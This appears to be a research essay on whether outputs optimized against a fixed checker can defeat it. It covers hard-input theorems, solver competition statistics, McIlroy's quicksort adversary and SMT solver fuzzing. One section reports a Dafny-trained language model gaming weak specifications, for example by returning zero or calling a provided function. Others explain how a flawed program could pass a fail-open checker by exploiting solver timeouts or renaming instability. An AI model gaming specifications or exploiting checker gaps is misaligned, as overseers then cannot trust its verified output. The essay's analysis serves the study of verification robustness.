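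Gutfreund and colleagues construct one distribution that works against every efficient solver, but generating it takes slightly more than polynomial time. The generator picks a random program from the beginning of a list of all programs, runs it, and outputs the result. As the inputs get longer, the generator draws from more of the list, which eventually includes an attack on any given solver. The proof guarantees only a tiny error rate for the solver. If the attack is program number $k$, the guaranteed rate is at most $3/(100k)$, and in a list ordered by length, a 1,000-bit program is around number $2^{1000}$.

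### Correct claims that take too long to confirm

A solver that is always correct and has no time limit can still be too slow to be useful. The relevant theorem is about tautologies, which are formulas that are true under every assignment. Checking that a program never crashes can require recognizing a tautology. For example, a program that evaluates a formula and divides by zero if the result is false will never crash if and only if the formula is a tautology. Recognizing tautologies is coNP-complete.

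An algorithm $A$ for tautologies is almost optimal if no other correct algorithm is much faster on any tautology. Formally, for every correct algorithm $B$ there is a constant $k$ such that

$$t_A(x) \le \big(t_B(x)+|x|\big)^k$$

for every tautology $x$, where $t$ is running time and $|x|$ is the length of $x$. A hard sequence for $A$ is a series of tautologies $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ such that a program can write $x_s$ in time polynomial in $s$, but $A$'s running time on $x_s$ exceeds every polynomial in $s$. Chen, Flum and Müller, in *Hard instances of algorithms and proof systems*, show that if tautologies have no almost optimal algorithm, then every algorithm for them has a hard sequence. The converse also holds.

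The proof uses claims about the correctness of other programs. For any program $A$ that accepts only tautologies, one such claim is that $A$, run for at most $s$ steps on formulas of length at most $s$, never accepts a non-tautology. A single wrongly accepted formula would refute this claim, so the claim is in coNP, and one can efficiently translate it into a formula that is a tautology exactly when the claim is true.

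Suppose some solver $B$ could confirm these claims in time polynomial in $s$ for every such program $A$, with an exponent that may depend on $A$. Chen and colleagues use $B$ to build an almost optimal algorithm. On input $x$, the algorithm runs many programs in parallel. When one of them accepts $x$, the algorithm runs $B$ to confirm that this program is reliable up to the size required, and accepts $x$ only if $B$ does so. The algorithm is at most polynomially slower than the fastest reliable program. If no almost optimal algorithm exists, $B$ must therefore take superpolynomial time on the claims about at least one reliable program, and those claims form the hard sequence.

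Nobody knows whether tautologies have an almost optimal algorithm. Assuming that they don't is at least as strong as assuming P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, any polynomial-time algorithm for tautologies is almost optimal. The result is also less useful to an attacker than the one about SAT, because it shows that a hard sequence exists but doesn't provide a way to find it from the solver's code. Chen and colleagues suspect that no efficient method can find such a sequence for every algorithm.

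Jan Krajíček had proved a similar theorem about proofs. A proof system for tautologies is an efficient program that takes a proof and outputs the tautology it establishes. It is optimal if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those in any other system. As Chen and colleagues restate the theorem, if no optimal proof system exists, then for every proof system a program can efficiently write a sequence of tautologies whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial. In that case, for any proof format an approver fixes in advance, some correct claims would be easy to write but impractical to prove in that format.

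### Simple inputs and the worst case

The theorems so far involve a generator built for a particular solver. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, found that a single distribution, called the universal distribution, is bad for every algorithm. It gives a string $x$ a probability of about $2^{-K(x)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, so simple strings are more likely. For example, a string of a million zeros has a short program, so it is more likely than a string of a million coin flips, which almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

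Under the universal distribution, an algorithm's average running time equals its worst-case running time up to a constant factor. This is because the worst input has a short description, "the alphabetically first input of length $n$ on which this algorithm takes longest", which a program can follow by trying every input of length $n$. The worst input therefore gets at least a fixed share $1/c$ of the probability of all inputs of that length, so the average is at least $1/c$ times the worst case. Bogdanov and Trevisan apply a similar argument to wrong answers. If an efficient algorithm's error rate on inputs of length $n$ stays below $1/n^3$ under the universal distribution, it makes only finitely many errors, because the first error at each length also has a short description and its probability alone would exceed $1/n^3$ for large $n$.

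Li and Vitanyi's example is Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm. On a randomly ordered list of $n$ items it takes about $n\log n$ steps on average, but its simple versions take about $n^2$ on lists that are already sorted. For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps versus a trillion. Sorted and nearly sorted lists are rare among all possible orderings, so an average over random orderings doesn't reveal the slowdown. Such lists are common in practice, and programmers responded by randomizing Quicksort or using other algorithms.

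The strength of this result for a real solver depends on the constant $c$, which can be as large as $2^L$, where $L$ is the length in bits of the worst input's description, including the algorithm itself. Suppose a solver's code compresses to 100,000 bits, and its worst case on formulas with 10,000 variables is $2^{10{,}000}$ steps. Dividing that by $2^{100{,}000}$ leaves far less than one step, so the theorem gives no useful bound for such formulas.

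Li and Vitanyi argue that averages under the universal distribution are more informative than averages over random inputs, because the universal distribution never falls more than a constant factor below any distribution a computer can generate. But such a distribution may give no weight at all to the worst inputs, so the reverse doesn't hold. A model can therefore produce many simple programs without producing any that are slow to check.

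The universal distribution is also impossible to compute. Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, replace $K(x)$ with $K^p(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within a polynomial time limit $p$. Under an assumption about the size of circuits, they show that a problem is easy on average under every samplable distribution if and only if, for every polynomial $p$, some algorithm solves it in time

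$$2^{O(K^p(x)-K(x)+\log|x|)}.$$

The difference $K^p(x)-K(x)$ is small for a string of zeros, because a short program prints it quickly, and for a typical random string, because no short program prints it. The difference is large only when $x$ has a short description that takes a long time to carry out, such as "the first input on which this solver takes longest". If a problem is easy on average in this strong sense, its hard inputs must be of this kind.

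### Worlds where hard inputs are hard to find

No one knows whether NP problems are easy on average. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five worlds consistent with current knowledge, using the story of a teacher who wants to give the young Gauss problems that Gauss cannot solve. Someone submitting an artifact to a checker is like the teacher setting problems for Gauss.

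| World | What is true in it | What a submitter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Nothing against a good enough solver |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average under every samplable distribution | Find hard inputs, at a cost comparable to solving them |
| Pessiland | NP is hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Generate hard inputs without knowing their answers |
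| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Generate hard inputs with known answers |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Also agree on such inputs and answers with an accomplice in public |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes, and the program that crashes only on the factors of a 2,048-bit number relies on that multiplication being hard to invert. In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, where one-way functions exist, an attacker can draw problems from a single distribution that is hard for every efficient solver and still know the answers, so replacing the solver with another efficient one doesn't help the approver. Impagliazzo considered Cryptomania closest to the real world because nobody had broken the main public-key systems. In *Computational Barriers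 to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) identify a natural setting in which, under cryptographic assumptions, filtering a language model's outputs for harmful content is computationally intractable.

Heuristica is the best case for the checker short of P = NP. There the teacher might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month. These figures follow from the definition of "easy on average", which requires the share of inputs that take more than $T$ steps to shrink at least as fast as some power of $1/T$. The number of random draws needed to find such an input therefore grows at least as fast as some power of $T$.

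*The Challenger-Solver game* (Gurevich, 1989) had described the same relation as a contest in which Challenger picks instances and Solver tries to solve them. If NP is easy on average, Solver's median time is polynomial in Challenger's time, but the mean may not be. In Gurevich's example, Challenger draws random strings of $n$ bits, and Solver spends $4^i$ steps on a string that begins with exactly $i$ zeros. The string of all zeros has probability $2^{-n}$ but takes $4^n$ steps, so it alone adds $2^n$ to the mean.

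The same example shows how weak a guarantee "polynomial" can be. Challenger needs about $2^i$ draws to get a string that begins with $i$ zeros, and Solver then needs at least $4^i$ steps, roughly the square of the number of draws. For $i = 20$, that is about a million draws and at least a trillion steps. Complexity theory classes this problem as easy on average, but a checker with a limit of a billion steps would time out on such an input, and a training run that samples a million outputs could find one by chance.

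Impagliazzo also warns that hard problems can build on each other. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. The time spent on earlier solutions counts toward thinking up the next problem, so the total time triples with every round. After 20 rounds, it is about 3.5 billion times the starting time. Running time could grow in the same way in a search that repeatedly uses a solver's output to construct its next input.

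The other reason is close to the claim about optimized artifacts. Suppose an engineer wants the smallest circuit that computes a certain function, and has a checker that correctly decides, for most circuits, whether they compute it. The engineer searches for the smallest circuit that passes. Impagliazzo points out that the checker's performance on most circuits is then irrelevant, because the search ends at minimal circuits, which might be the rare ones on which the checker fails. Heuristica's guarantee covers only efficiently generated inputs, and finding minimal circuits seems to take exponential time, so the guarantee does not cover them. An efficient search that stops at a fairly small circuit does generate a samplable distribution, so the guarantee would apply to it, though possibly with a different or slower checker.

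By the Impagliazzo–Levin theorem, if every NP problem is easy on average for uniformly random inputs, then every NP problem is easy on average for every samplable distribution. The choice of distribution can make a particular problem harder, but it can make an NP problem hard on average only if some NP problem is already hard on average for uniformly random inputs. One of the proofs that Bogdanov and Trevisan present treats the generator as a function from random bits $r$ to an instance $x$. The solver recovers random bits that would have produced $x$, then answers the question "does the generator turn $r$ into a yes-instance?" This is an NP question about uniformly random bits, so it is easy on average by assumption. The solver can recover the bits because otherwise one-way functions would exist, and they would give NP problems that are hard on average, contradicting the assumption.

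This defense requires the solver's designer to know the generator and build the solver around it. An approver with a fixed checker has done neither. The same requirement explains why Heuristica does not contradict the 2007 theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues. In Heuristica, the solver may take time polynomial in the generator's running time. In the theorem, the solver's time limit is fixed first, and the generator then has enough time to run the solver on larger inputs. Which result better describes a real approval process depends largely on who has more computation and who moves last, which is always the submitter when the checker is fixed.

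### What carries over to a real checker

None of these theorems relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so Anthropic's refutation of it in October 2026 does not affect them. The procedure for finding a solver's errors works for any efficient algorithm that fails on SAT, whether or not P = NP. Only the claim that every efficient algorithm fails requires assuming P ≠ NP or, for randomized solvers, that NP has no efficient randomized algorithms. Li and Vitanyi assume nothing unproved about running time. Antunes and Fortnow assume that some problems solvable in exponential time need exponentially large circuits, even with powerful extra gates, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not contradict that assumption.

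The refutation makes it harder to read these theorems as statements about practical difficulty. P ≠ NP only means that solvers eventually need more than polynomial time, which could happen only at impractically large lengths. Gurevich's dialogue mentions a hypothetical SAT algorithm with the superpolynomial running time $n^{(\ln\ln n)/3}$. For a formula of a billion symbols, this is about $n^{1.01}$, barely more than the time needed to read the formula. If this algorithm were stopped after $n^2$ steps, it would still give the right answer for every formula shorter than about $10^{175}$ symbols. The 2007 theorem would apply to the stopped version, but would find errors only beyond that length. If an approver rejects programs above a certain size, only finitely many inputs are possible, and a theorem about infinitely many lengths guarantees nothing about them.

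Even when errors exist at practical lengths, the general procedure for finding them is slow. Suppose a solver has a limit of $n^3$ steps. For formulas of 100 symbols, that is a million steps, or a millisecond at a billion steps per second. The formula $\Phi_{100}$ has to describe such a run, so under the standard translation it has at least a million symbols. The solver's limit on an input of that size is $10^{18}$ steps, or 32 years, and the search may call the solver many times. Gutfreund and colleagues give a bound of $n^{da^2}$ for a solver with limit $n^a$, where $d$ is a constant. That bound is for a method that works against every solver, and exploiting a particular weakness can take far less time. For example, a solver that is slow at factoring can be given the product of two primes, which takes a fraction of a second to compute.

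A training run has some of the advantages of the generator in the 2007 theorem. The checker's time limit applies to each output separately, while the optimizer can use the computation of the whole run to learn which outputs pass. But the optimizer doesn't write formulas about the checker's errors, so it has to find a hard input, or something close to one, another way. The theorems prove that no fixed, efficient solver is safe from every efficient generator, but they don't prove that training will find a generator that defeats the solver.

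A hard input can be a flawed artifact or a correct one. Vereshchagin's formulas correspond to programs that crash, so a fail-open rule wrongly approves them and a fail-closed rule rightly rejects them. The tautologies of Chen and colleagues correspond to programs that never crash, but confirming this takes too long, so a fail-open rule rightly approves them and a fail-closed rule wrongly rejects them. Li and Vitanyi's slow inputs can be of either kind.

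Bogdanov and Trevisan also distinguish errorless algorithms, which may return "don't know" but are otherwise right, from heuristic algorithms, which may return wrong answers. Replacing every "don't know" with an arbitrary answer turns an errorless algorithm into a heuristic one, and a fail-open rule does this by turning every missing verdict into an approval. In 1995, Impagliazzo listed the reverse direction for NP as an open question: if NP is easy on average in the heuristic sense, is it also easy on average in the errorless sense?

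A flawed program cannot get past a sound checker with a fail-closed rule through hard inputs alone, but it can through bugs or unmodeled cases. No theorem about the difficulty of SAT establishes how common those are.

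## What solver statistics on human-written programs measure

The complexity theorems do not show how often hard inputs occur in practice. Solver competitions offer some evidence, because the organizers run every solver on the same problems with the same time limit. Solvers do very well on some kinds of problem and badly on others, so their average results depend heavily on how the organizers collected the problems.

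### Results from the competitions

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning solver in the main track solved 327 of 400 formulas, or 82%, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. The set included 184 new submissions, 116 previously unused old submissions, and 100 formulas from an anniversary track. Entrants submit their own formulas, and the organizers use at most 20 from each entrant. The organizers listed the answer as unknown for 62 formulas. Wrong answers barely affect the results, because the organizers disqualify any solver that gives one and count a claim that a formula is unsatisfiable only if a separate program confirms the proof.

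The 2026 winner solved only 276 formulas in the same time, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that entered the competition. The organizers had chosen a new set of formulas, so the lower count doesn't mean solvers got worse. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* gives the set's planned size as 300 to 600, so 276 could be anywhere from 46% to 92% of the set. The group's own solver solved 300 formulas in one track, with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds per formula, and 301 in another, with 800 cores and 200 seconds. If both tracks used the same formulas, five times as much processor time solved only one more.

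SMT solvers have a more uneven record. At their annual competition, SMT-COMP (2025), the best solver handled 10,523 of 10,703 formulas about fixed-width machine integers, or 98.3%, with a limit of 20 minutes. The solver Yices2 answered all 3,821 formulas in SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025), averaging less than half a second each.

Those formulas contain no quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every x". Success is much rarer with quantifiers, which verification languages such as Dafny use heavily. In SMT-COMP's *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025), the best solver, cvc5, answered 39% of 4,426 formulas and timed out on all the others. SMT-COMP's *ABV (Single Query Track)* (2025) and SMT-COMP's *UFBV (Single Query Track)* (2025) cover two other groups with quantifiers, where many runs ended early without an answer:

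| Formulas | Solver | Solved | Timed out | Stopped early without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrays and machine integers (2,487) | cvc5 | 1,315 | 448 | 724 |
| Arrays and machine integers (2,487) | UltimateEliminator+MathSAT | 365 | 1 | 2,121 |
| Functions and machine integers (144) | Bitwuzla | 96 | 48 | 0 |
| Functions and machine integers (144) | cvc5 | 96 | 18 | 30 |

In the last two rows, Bitwuzla and cvc5 answered the same number of formulas, but Bitwuzla timed out on every failure and cvc5 on fewer than half. Whether a failure is a timeout or an unknown result therefore depends on the solver as well as the formula. An approver who rejects timeouts but accepts unknown results would accept 30 of these cases with cvc5 and none with Bitwuzla. The formulas come from SMT-LIB, a public library that researchers contribute to, and SMT-COMP groups them by the logical theories they use.

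SV-COMP, a competition for tools that verify whole programs, is the closest competition to the no-crash example. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports results on 36,402 tasks in C. Each task combines a program, a property such as "no integer overflows", and the expected verdict, and each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per task. CPAchecker, which finished second overall, solved 21,632 tasks, or 59%. It also gave 930 correct answers whose supporting evidence no other tool confirmed, and four false alarms. The remaining 13,836 tasks, or 38%, had no usable verdict, and a fail-open rule would approve them all.

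The average conceals large differences between categories. These are the winners' results:

| Category | Winner | Tasks solved | Flawed programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Symbiotic | 92% | 2 |
| Termination | PROTON | 83% | 0 |
| Integer overflow | UParalizer | 82% | 0 |
| Concurrency | Deagle | 80% | 3 |
| Unreachable errors | CPAchecker | 56% | 0 |
| Software systems | Mopsa | 44% | 0 |

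The bottom row contains the most realistic code, including Linux device drivers and the BusyBox command-line tools. The top row is mostly Juliet, a set of small test programs written to show particular flaws or their corrections. Juliet supplies 3,271 of the 4,145 memory-safety tasks (SV-COMP, 2026), and CPAchecker earned the maximum score on Juliet. The 92% is therefore a very poor guide for a team that verifies device drivers.

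Because the expected verdicts are available, these results also give false-acceptance rates. Symbiotic accepted two of the 2,156 flawed programs in the memory-safety tasks, so $\rho^+$ is about 0.09%. Of the 604 flawed concurrent programs, Deagle accepted 3 (0.5%) and the third-placed tool, iekke, accepted 22 (3.6%). A correct proof earns two points and a wrong one loses 32, so claiming that a program is correct raises the expected score only when the tool is more than 32/34, or 94%, likely to be right. Developers therefore have a reason to make their tools return "unknown" in doubtful cases.

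Competition organizers also adjust the difficulty of their problem sets. According to CRIL's *Benchmarks selection*, the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, which uses formulas built from inequalities over true-or-false variables, limited its number of easy problems because solvers had finished many of the 2025 problems very quickly. The percentage of such a set that a solver completes may understate how well it does in everyday use.

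### Why solvers cope with so many inputs

Most leading SAT solvers assign variables one at a time and work out the consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they record a new constraint that rules out its cause. This works well when a few variables determine most of the others, as the inputs of a circuit determine every signal inside it. A single recorded constraint may then eliminate a huge number of assignments.

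Researchers have tried to make this idea precise with backdoors, which are small sets of variables that, once set, make the rest of the formula easy to solve. If a solver finds a backdoor of 15 variables in a formula with 10,000, it has at most $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ easy cases to try instead of $2^{10{,}000}$ assignments. But backdoors are only part of an explanation, and researchers still disagree about why solvers do so well on industrial formulas.

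In Computational Complexity's *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024), Fortnow points out that the solvers' practical success doesn't mean we live in Heuristica, a world where cryptography would fail. SAT researchers at the Simons Institute suggested to him that the hard problems are the ones designed to be hard. Fortnow doesn't know how to express this mathematically, but mentions learning theory and time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity as possible starting points.

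Random formulas are a partial exception to the SAT researchers' rule. In *Structure vs Combinatorics in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2013) considers formulas whose clauses each contain $k$ randomly chosen variables. Nobody designs the individual formulas, but someone has to choose their density, the number of clauses per variable, and their difficulty depends on it. Between densities of roughly $2^k \ln k / k$ and $2^k \ln 2$, satisfying assignments exist but form a vast number of separate clusters, and Barak knew of no efficient algorithm for finding one. For $k = 10$, this range is about 236 to 710 clauses per variable.

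If the SAT researchers are right, whether typical-case solver statistics still apply to programs optimized to pass a checker depends largely on whether optimizing for approval produces hard problems for the solver, as deliberately designing for difficulty does. That is plausible if the checker accepts programs when the solver fails to reach an answer (fail-open), but not if it rejects them (fail-closed).

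Solvers also do well because their developers tune them on the kinds of problems that appear in competitions. SV-COMP has a training phase in which teams submit a verifier, inspect its results on the public tasks, fix its bugs and submit again. Beyer and Strejček count 7.5 million verification runs during training, against 1.07 million in one complete run of the final evaluation. The organizers freeze the tasks only about two weeks before the training phase ends, so teams can practice on most of the final tasks beforehand.

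This tuning goes beyond memorizing answers. The leading solvers in the 2020 SAT Competition were the same on the newly submitted formulas as on the full set. Armin Biere, who develops SAT solvers, reran past winners on the 2022 formulas and found steady progress, from 237 solved by the 2016 winner to 284 by the 2021 winner, but the 2023 winner solved only 272. Even the best solvers' ranking can change from one year's formulas to another's.

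In all these competitions, developers adapt the solver to the inputs. Optimization against a fixed checker instead changes the inputs and leaves the solver as it is. A high score after years of tuning shows how well the solver handles inputs its developers knew about, but gives little information about inputs that a search might find after the tuning stops.

### Authors who edit until the solver succeeds

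People who write verified software also adapt their programs to the checker. When Dafny fails to verify a function, they can split it into smaller ones, state an intermediate fact for the solver to use, or replace a clever loop with a plainer one. This takes a lot of work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives typical ratios of 3 to 10 lines of proof for each line of code in published projects.

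Suppose programmers write 1,000 functions for a project, and the solver verifies 600 at the first attempt. They rework the other 400 until those pass too, then publish the project. Anyone who later runs the same solver on it will find a success rate near 100%, although the rate on first drafts was 60%. The later figure reflects the programmers' rework as well as the solver's ability. If a language model that writes each function once replaces the programmers, the 60% rate is a better guide to how often the solver will succeed, though even that assumes the model makes choices similar to theirs.

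Benchmark collections have a milder version of this bias. Every SV-COMP task needs an expected verdict, so a program whose correctness nobody can determine can't enter the collection in the usual way. SAT Competition admits formulas with unknown answers, but they are a minority.

A reader commenting on Fortnow's essay writes that it is easy to construct small formulas that defeat SAT solvers, but that solver developers ignore them because they don't occur in industrial problems. People who translate their problems into formulas avoid the same patterns because they know that solvers handle them badly, so the weaknesses persist without doing much harm. Another reader adds that solvers often fail in practice but that people seldom publish the failures, so the literature probably makes solvers look better than they are.

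Published proofs can also depend on details that don't affect their meaning. The Mariposa study by Yi Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this on the queries that large verified projects send to an SMT solver. Their tool renames symbols, reorders statements and changes the solver's random seed, none of which affects whether the query is true. A query is unstable if the solver succeeds on some of these versions but fails on others. Most queries were stable, but the unstable ones are a nuisance to maintainers because an unrelated edit can make a working proof time out.

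Instability matters for optimized programs because a submitter can exploit it to change the solver's result without changing what the program does. If the program is correct, the submitter can try different variable names until the solver finishes in time, which is harmless. If the program is flawed and the checker fails open, accepting programs when the solver times out, the submitter can try names until it does. The share of queries that are unstable under random changes doesn't measure how often such a search would succeed, because the submitter can try many versions and keep one that gets the desired result.

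### Programs written by language models

A comparison between human-written and AI-written programs has to distinguish a model that simply writes code from one trained on the solver's verdicts. A model that simply writes code tends to write it differently than human authors do. The claim about optimized artifacts concerns the model trained on the verdicts, which has had thousands of opportunities to learn what the solver accepts.

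Tan trained models of the second kind with Dafny as the checker. The first was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 618 programming tasks. It earned a reward of 1 for a program that passed verification, 0.1 for one that compiled but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. A separate check gave 0 to programs that altered the specification or switched verification off. A timeout therefore earned no more than a failed proof, which makes the rule fail-closed.

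On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 over about 430 training steps. The system logged outputs for five held-out tasks at each checkpoint. Tan examined these outputs and found that the model had often avoided the intended problem. One specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned zero. Another contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The outputs also became shorter and more repetitive during training.

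The specification as written allowed these programs, so the solver made no mistake about them. They are unmodeled cases, and were probably quicker to verify than a real solution would have been. Five tasks are too few to estimate how common such programs were across all 265, but the direction is what one would expect from a fail-closed rule.

Tan next used another language model to rate 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful and not too revealing. On held-out tasks from this set, the reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 with the same training method, then fell to 0.097. The new tasks were also harder and came from more sources, so the lower scores don't show how much of the earlier gain came from weak specifications.

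In a third experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model had four attempts at each task and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. Training raised the share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts from 5.4% to 31.1%. The results for single attempts are more useful for a comparison with human code:

| Single attempts on held-out tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 5% | about 67% |
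| Verified | about 1–2% | about 10% |
| Verified, as a share of those that compiled | about 20–40% | about 15% |

Before training, roughly 70% of attempts weren't in the required format, so they never reached the solver and could not time out. This alone would make the untrained model's overall timeout rate look low. Human benchmark programs nearly always compile, so a fair comparison should count timeouts only among programs that compile.

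The last row, calculated from Tan's approximate figures, shows that the verified share of compiling programs fell during training, even as the total number verified rose. The model may have learned to write compiling code for harder tasks without being able to prove that code correct, or more of its programs may have been difficult for the solver. These results can't distinguish the two explanations, because the 85% figure for programs that compiled but didn't verify counts timeouts and failed proofs together.

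The claim predicts how that 85% should divide. Testing it would require measuring timeouts and unknown results among compiling programs before and after training, with the same tasks and solver. Tan's experiment did not measure these, and even if it had, the results would apply only to fail-closed rewards.

### Forecasting the next input

A typical-case statistic can be used to predict results on new inputs from the process that produced the sample. For the 2025 SAT Competition, the 95% confidence interval for the winner's solve rate is about 78% to 86%, if the 400 formulas are independent draws from some larger supply. They aren't quite independent, because one entrant can contribute up to 20 formulas from the same application. In the extreme case where formulas come in groups of 20 and the solver solves all or none of each group, the sample is equivalent to only 20 independent draws, and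 the interval widens to roughly 65% to 99%.

The interval covers only sampling error, not changes in who writes the inputs, how they edit them, or which ones the organizers select. If a software team has measured its solver on ten years of its engineers' code, the figure is a reasonable forecast of how the solver will perform on the same engineers' next project. It becomes a guess when a language model starts writing the code, and if the model is trained against the solver, every update changes the process that produces the code again.

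The team can still freeze the current model's weights, take a fresh sample of its outputs, and measure the rates of timeouts, unknown results and (where someone can establish the truth) false acceptances. These rates are valid forecasts for further single drafts from the same model on similar tasks, and the $n\varepsilon$ bound turns them into upper limits for small searches. The 1.7% of machine-integer formulas left unsolved at SMT-COMP can't serve as $\varepsilon$, because those formulas didn't come from the model.

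## Tests with inputs built to defeat a checker

Competition organizers look for hard problems rather than ones that make a solver give a wrong answer. Wan and colleagues list three ways to test a verifier: comparing its verdicts with human labels, training a policy on those verdicts, and searching for inputs it scores wrongly. Researchers have run such searches against SMT solvers, neural-network verifiers and test suites that do well in ordinary use. An older search, against a sorting routine, is the easiest to follow step by step.

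### A comparison function that slows down quicksort

Quicksort picks one item in a list, the pivot, and compares the rest with it. It puts the smaller items on one side and the larger ones on the other, then does the same with each side. This is fast when the pivots split the list fairly evenly. Bentley and McIlroy's *Engineering a Sort Function* (1993) quotes Tony Hoare's result that sorting $n$ items in random order takes about $1.386\,n\log_2 n$ comparisons on average. For 4,096 items, that is about 68,000.

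C's standard sorting routine, qsort, does not read the values of the items it sorts. The caller supplies a function that takes two items and returns which is smaller. In *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, McIlroy (1999) wrote a comparison function that starts with no values and assigns them as the sort proceeds. With it, he forced qsort to make far more comparisons than usual without reading or changing its code.

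Every item begins as "gas", which means that its value is undecided but larger than every value decided so far. The function then follows three rules:

- If both items are gas, it freezes one of them by giving it the next unused value (0, then 1, then 2, and so on).
- If one item is frozen and the other is gas, the frozen one is smaller.
- If both are frozen, it compares their values.

The slowdown depends on freezing the pivot early. The function can't tell directly which item is the pivot, but the pivot takes part in every comparison while qsort splits the list. The function therefore keeps track of the gas item that most recently remained unfrozen after a comparison, and freezes that item if it is compared with another gas item. If the pivot isn't frozen the first time it is compared with another gas item, it is frozen the second time.

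At most two items freeze during each split. The rest are still gas, so they all count as larger than the pivot and end up on the same side. The qsort in Digital Unix, which uses the middle item as the pivot, freezes exactly two items per split. The remaining list then shrinks by two each time instead of roughly halving, and for even $n$ the total is

$$(n-1)+(n-3)+\dots+1=\frac{n^2}{4}.$$

For 4,096 items, this is 4,194,304 comparisons. A copy of the program in the source code of the OpenBSD operating system, McIlroy's *antiqsort.c*, lists counts for other routines at the same size:

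| Routine | Comparisons for 4,096 items | Relative to quicksort's average |
|---|---|---|
| Quicksort, random pivot | 8,388,649 | 123 times |
| Quicksort, Digital Unix | 4,194,304 | 62 times |
| Quicksort, Bentley and McIlroy | 1,645,585 | 24 times |
| Introsort | 151,580 | 2.2 times |
| Heapsort | 48,233 | 0.7 times |

Introsort does much better because it starts as quicksort but, when the splits go badly, switches to heapsort, which has a good worst case. McIlroy's method of building bad inputs is also specific to quicksort. He found that against insertion sort it forced only $n-1$ comparisons, the fewest possible. This fits the complexity theorems, in which every solver has its own bad inputs.

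The function's answers are always consistent with one fixed ordering, which it can output as a list at the end. Running the Digital Unix qsort on that list reproduces the slow run. If a quicksort picks its pivots at random, the list is bad only for the random choices made in that run, so a new run would probably be fast. A checker that makes fresh random choices therefore has some protection against an artifact prepared in advance, but not against an opponent that can react during the check. McIlroy's function receives every comparison, whereas a model in training usually receives one verdict per submission.

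### Wrong answers from SMT solvers

SMT solvers rarely give wrong answers in competitions, and none of the SMT-COMP runs tabulated earlier produced one. Ordinary use has exposed some soundness bugs, which make a solver answer "satisfiable" for an unsatisfiable formula, or the reverse. In *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) counted fewer than 150 reported soundness bugs in Z3 from April 2015 to October 2019, and fewer than 50 in over nine years in CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5.

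They then tested both solvers by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Their tool, OpFuzz, takes an existing formula and replaces one operator with another that accepts the same types. One starting formula was

$$\frac{2a}{a} > a\cdot a > 1,$$

and two rounds of replacement turned it into

$$\frac{2a}{a} = \frac{a}{a} = 1.$$

No nonzero $a$ satisfies the formula, because the first fraction is then 2. But the SMT-LIB standard lets division by zero take any value, so $a = 0$ satisfies it if $0/0$ is set to 1. Z3 incorrectly returned "unsatisfiable". If the formula had described the ways a program could crash, a checker relying on Z3 would have accepted the program.

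OpFuzz detects errors by comparing two solvers, so it misses any that they share. The same researchers' other tool, YinYang, avoids this by constructing formulas with known answers. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, start from two satisfiable formulas, such as "$x>0$ and $x>1$" and "$y<0$ and $y<1$". They introduce $z = x+y$ and replace some occurrences of $x$ with $z-y$ and some of $y$ with $z-x$:

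$$x>0,\quad z-y>1,\quad z-x<0,\quad y<1.$$

The values $x=2$, $y=-1$ and $z=1$ satisfy all four conditions. Any solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong, whatever other solvers answer.

The fuzzer *Once4All* (2025) used GPT-4 to write programs that generate formulas in each logical theory, based on that theory's documentation. *CAST Continuous Fuzzing for SMT Solvers* (2026) tests solvers continuously as developers change them, combining operator replacement with comparisons between solvers.

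| Tool | Scale of the search | Bugs | Soundness bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YinYang | 4 months | 45 | 29 | 64% |
| OpFuzz | 1 year | 819 | 184 | 22% |
| *Once4All* | about 10 million formulas | 45 | 4 | 9% |
| CAST | 90 days | 42 | 12 | 29% |

The first two rows count bugs that the solvers' developers confirmed. The *Once4All* row counts reported bugs, of which developers confirmed 43. Most of the bugs *Once4All* found were crashes, which leave the approver without a verdict. By September 2022, the Yin-Yang project, which includes OpFuzz and YinYang, had found 463 soundness bugs in Z3 and CVC4 or cvc5. It had also found 31 incompleteness bugs, in which a solver returns "unknown" for a formula it should be able to decide.

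These counts don't contradict the competition results, because the two are out of different totals. *Once4All* tested ten million formulas and found 727 that triggered a bug of any kind, or about one in 14,000, even though it started from formulas that had triggered bugs in the past. A competition with several thousand formulas could easily miss such errors. A fuzzer finds them because it can try millions of inputs, and a single input that triggers an error is enough.

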